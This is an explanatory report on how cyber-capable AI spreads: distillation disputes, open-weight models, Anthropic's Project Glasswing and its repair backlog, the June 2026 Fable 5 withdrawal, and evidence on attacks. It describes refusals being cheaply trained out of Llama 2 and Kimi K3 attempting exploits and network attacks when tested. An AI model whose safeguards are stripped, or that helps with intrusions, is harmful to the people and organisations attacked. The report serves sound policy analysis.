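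The US government took up the complaint in September 2026, when three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, denying that it trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models but acknowledging that its training data included web pages with many answers those models had written. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, and developers do commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. DeepSeek published several distilled from R1. American companies' terms of use forbid customers from using it to build competing models, but breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime.

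Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much their progress depends on distillation. The companies still need their own chips, data and engineers, and a model trained only on another model's answers will tend to stay behind it, so distillation is more likely to narrow the gap than to close it.

Countermeasures also affect honest users. OpenAI has hidden the full chain of thought of its reasoning models since o1, partly to stop competitors from copying it, so customers cannot check it either.

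### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them. It cannot ban users or patch their copies, and users can remove the refusals it trained into the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of further training.

An attacker may not need to get around Kimi K3's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal can't do that, so although the American models are much better at hacking, they may give a criminal less help than their scores suggest. Kimi K3's lag in test scores therefore probably overstates the protection that defenders have.

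American law is badly suited to stopping publication because export rules have long exempted published information. This exemption helped PGP's developers send their source code abroad in books. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of model weights once they release them. The Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights in January 2025. They covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Trump administration dropped them that May.

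The 2026 Sanders and Casar bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced system, which would presumably cover publishing its weights. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That might protect the government from flaws hidden in the models, but attackers could still download them.

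Any rule that covered only American developers would leave out the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Chinese policy has favoured open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for supporting open-source communities and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to them. By publishing weights, Chinese companies also win users abroad who might not trust a Chinese server with their data.

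Financial pressure could end the free release of model weights sooner than law. When weights are free, any hosting company can sell the same model, and Stewart puts Moonshot's and DeepSeek's revenues at only about $1 billion a year each. If either company decided it had to charge for its best model, it could keep the next set of weights private, but those it has already published would stay in circulation.

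The case for open models is partly that they help defenders. Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its own systems only because it had an open-weight model that no company could restrict. Open models also let a hospital or law firm keep its data on its own machines, let researchers study a model directly, and protect users from suddenly losing access. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reviewed open-weight models and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. At that time no open-weight model could break into a simulated company network by itself, so the finding needs updating, but the recommendation still looks sensible.

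### A head start for defenders

Anthropic used a containment strategy for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model but kept it from the public. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to use the time before they did.

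Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned open-source software and found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The flaw has since been fixed. In June Anthropic brought in more organisations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

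Progress on open-source software has been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happened to each finding.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
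| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or about 21 a week since the April launch. At this pace, the remaining 4,458 would take just over four years. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. The backlog is still growing much faster than maintainers are fixing flaws.

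Companies fixing their own code did far better than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported that customers of its security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 700 a week. The difference has more to do with staff than with AI, because these companies employ people to do this work and can change their own software without asking anyone, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

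The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity. Garrity found only 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September, while total findings had grown by nearly 12,000. The 217 figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and Anthropic's count of 629 includes fixes that maintainers did not announce. But on either count, Garrity is right that flaws are being found much faster than they are being fixed.

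Entries marked as duplicates in the ledger also rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Garrity attributes this to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Some duplicates may only be Claude finding the same flaw twice, but if other researchers found many of these flaws, attackers could find them too.

Anthropic has responded by sending reports faster. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to maintainers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 of the 34 published reports about their software and rejected 19 as not being security flaws. That is a far lower confirmation rate than the 94% outside firms found, although one project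 is a small sample. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy will also commit the company to agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings.

### Government control over releases

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and gave selected defenders a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

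The voluntary testing scheme President Trump had set up by executive order a week earlier gave the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad or inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans.

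The same department treats chips much more leniently. A Chinese company may generally rent restricted Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet, but in June a Canadian could not use Fable 5 without a licence. Khawam notes that the legal basis for counting access to a hosted model as an export has drawn scrutiny. In practice, a ban on foreign access works only if the company can tell which users are foreign.

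Anthropic restored Fable 5 from 1 July. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it returned with new filters, safeguards that CAISI had tested, and a proposed industry scale for scoring how serious a bypass of a model's refusals is. The newsletter also reports that Amazon found the behaviour it had raised concerns about in every leading model it tested, including its own. Anthropic made a similar point about weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, in an announcement quoted in mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*.

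If so, the withdrawal delayed attackers very little, because they could already get the same help elsewhere, but it delayed defenders, who lost Mythos 5 as well. The new filters are an improvement, but Anthropic might have added them without a shutdown. The strongest argument for the directive is that the government could not know in advance that the alarming behaviour was common. Testing before release would have been a better way to find out, and that was the purpose of the order signed ten days earlier.

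The episode showed that the American government can recall a hosted model within hours. It used the same leverage more gently when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A government that relies on recalls will therefore put the most pressure on companies that can already monitor and ban their users, and the least on models that nobody monitors.

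### How much time the measures gained

| Measure | Strategy | Time gained | Main leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Containment, with a frontier target | Up to two years in computing power, much less in models | Rented chips, smuggling, Huawei |
| Secret weights | Prevention of copying | At most four to seven months in hacking ability | Distillation, independent development |
| Project Glasswing | Containment | Nine weeks before a public model of the same class | Other companies' models |
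| June withdrawal | Prevention, briefly | 19 days at most | Similar models already on sale |

These times overlap, so they cannot be added together. Chip controls and secrecy both contribute to the lag between closed and open-weight models, and nobody can say how much each contributes. Export controls have probably gained the most time, since they have held back a large rival for four years, but they also cost American chip makers sales and gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

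Whether the time was enough depends on who had to use it. Mozilla needed about one browser release cycle, so nine weeks was plenty. Open-source maintainers would need years at their current pace, so neither nine weeks nor seven months would be enough. Extending the lag by a few more months would help them much less than paying more people to check and repair their software.

### Whether the spread has caused harm

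In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults whether they had experienced cyber incidents. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman found no detectable increase after Fable 5's launch, which counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks on ordinary people.

The polls are weaker evidence than they look. If each had 1,000 respondents and the true share of victims rose by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, the polls would miss the change about seven times in ten. People often learn only months later that someone has stolen their data, and polls of individuals provide little information about attacks on companies. The first poll also took place after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared, so it can't serve as a baseline from before the most capable models.

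Other figures are hard to interpret. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as Garrity thinks, or that the programme succeeded in getting flaws fixed before attackers knew about them. Epoch AI (2026) recorded a jump in disclosures of serious flaws, and thinks some of it came from more people looking for them. Someone is also usually trying to fix a flaw that has been disclosed.

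24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a social media post's claim that "Rand Group" estimated yearly incidents had risen from 3,500 to almost 10,000. Neither the article nor the post explains what counts as an incident. Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents for its 2026 report, so the smaller figures must cover some narrow category, and it is impossible to judge the trend without knowing which one.

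Verizon's report does suggest that attackers have changed their methods. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), they got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and with stolen passwords or other credentials in 13%. Verizon's figures a year earlier were 20% and 22%. Its annual reports normally cover the year to the previous October, so this shift probably began before Mythos Preview existed. The shift makes slow repairs more dangerous, whether people or AI are finding the flaws.

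Results on tests of AI hacking ability have changed faster than the number of recorded attacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, in which half had AI tools such as GPT-5. It found limited evidence that the tools helped. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude models working as agents, which carry out a task themselves instead of advising a person. The agents solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The challenges are puzzles with planted flaws and no defenders, so solving them does not mean a novice could break into a bank. One of the Claude models was Opus 4.6, and by June GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that is free to download, performed about as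 well on AISI's short hacking tasks.

None of these sources can measure the rare disasters that most worry people who favour prevention. If AI had made catastrophic attacks likely enough to happen once every three years on average, the chance of seeing none in the eight months since April would still be about 80%, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence against that level of risk. Data on ordinary incidents can show whether defenders are coping with ordinary crime, but the risk of a catastrophe has to be estimated from what the models can do and who can get them.
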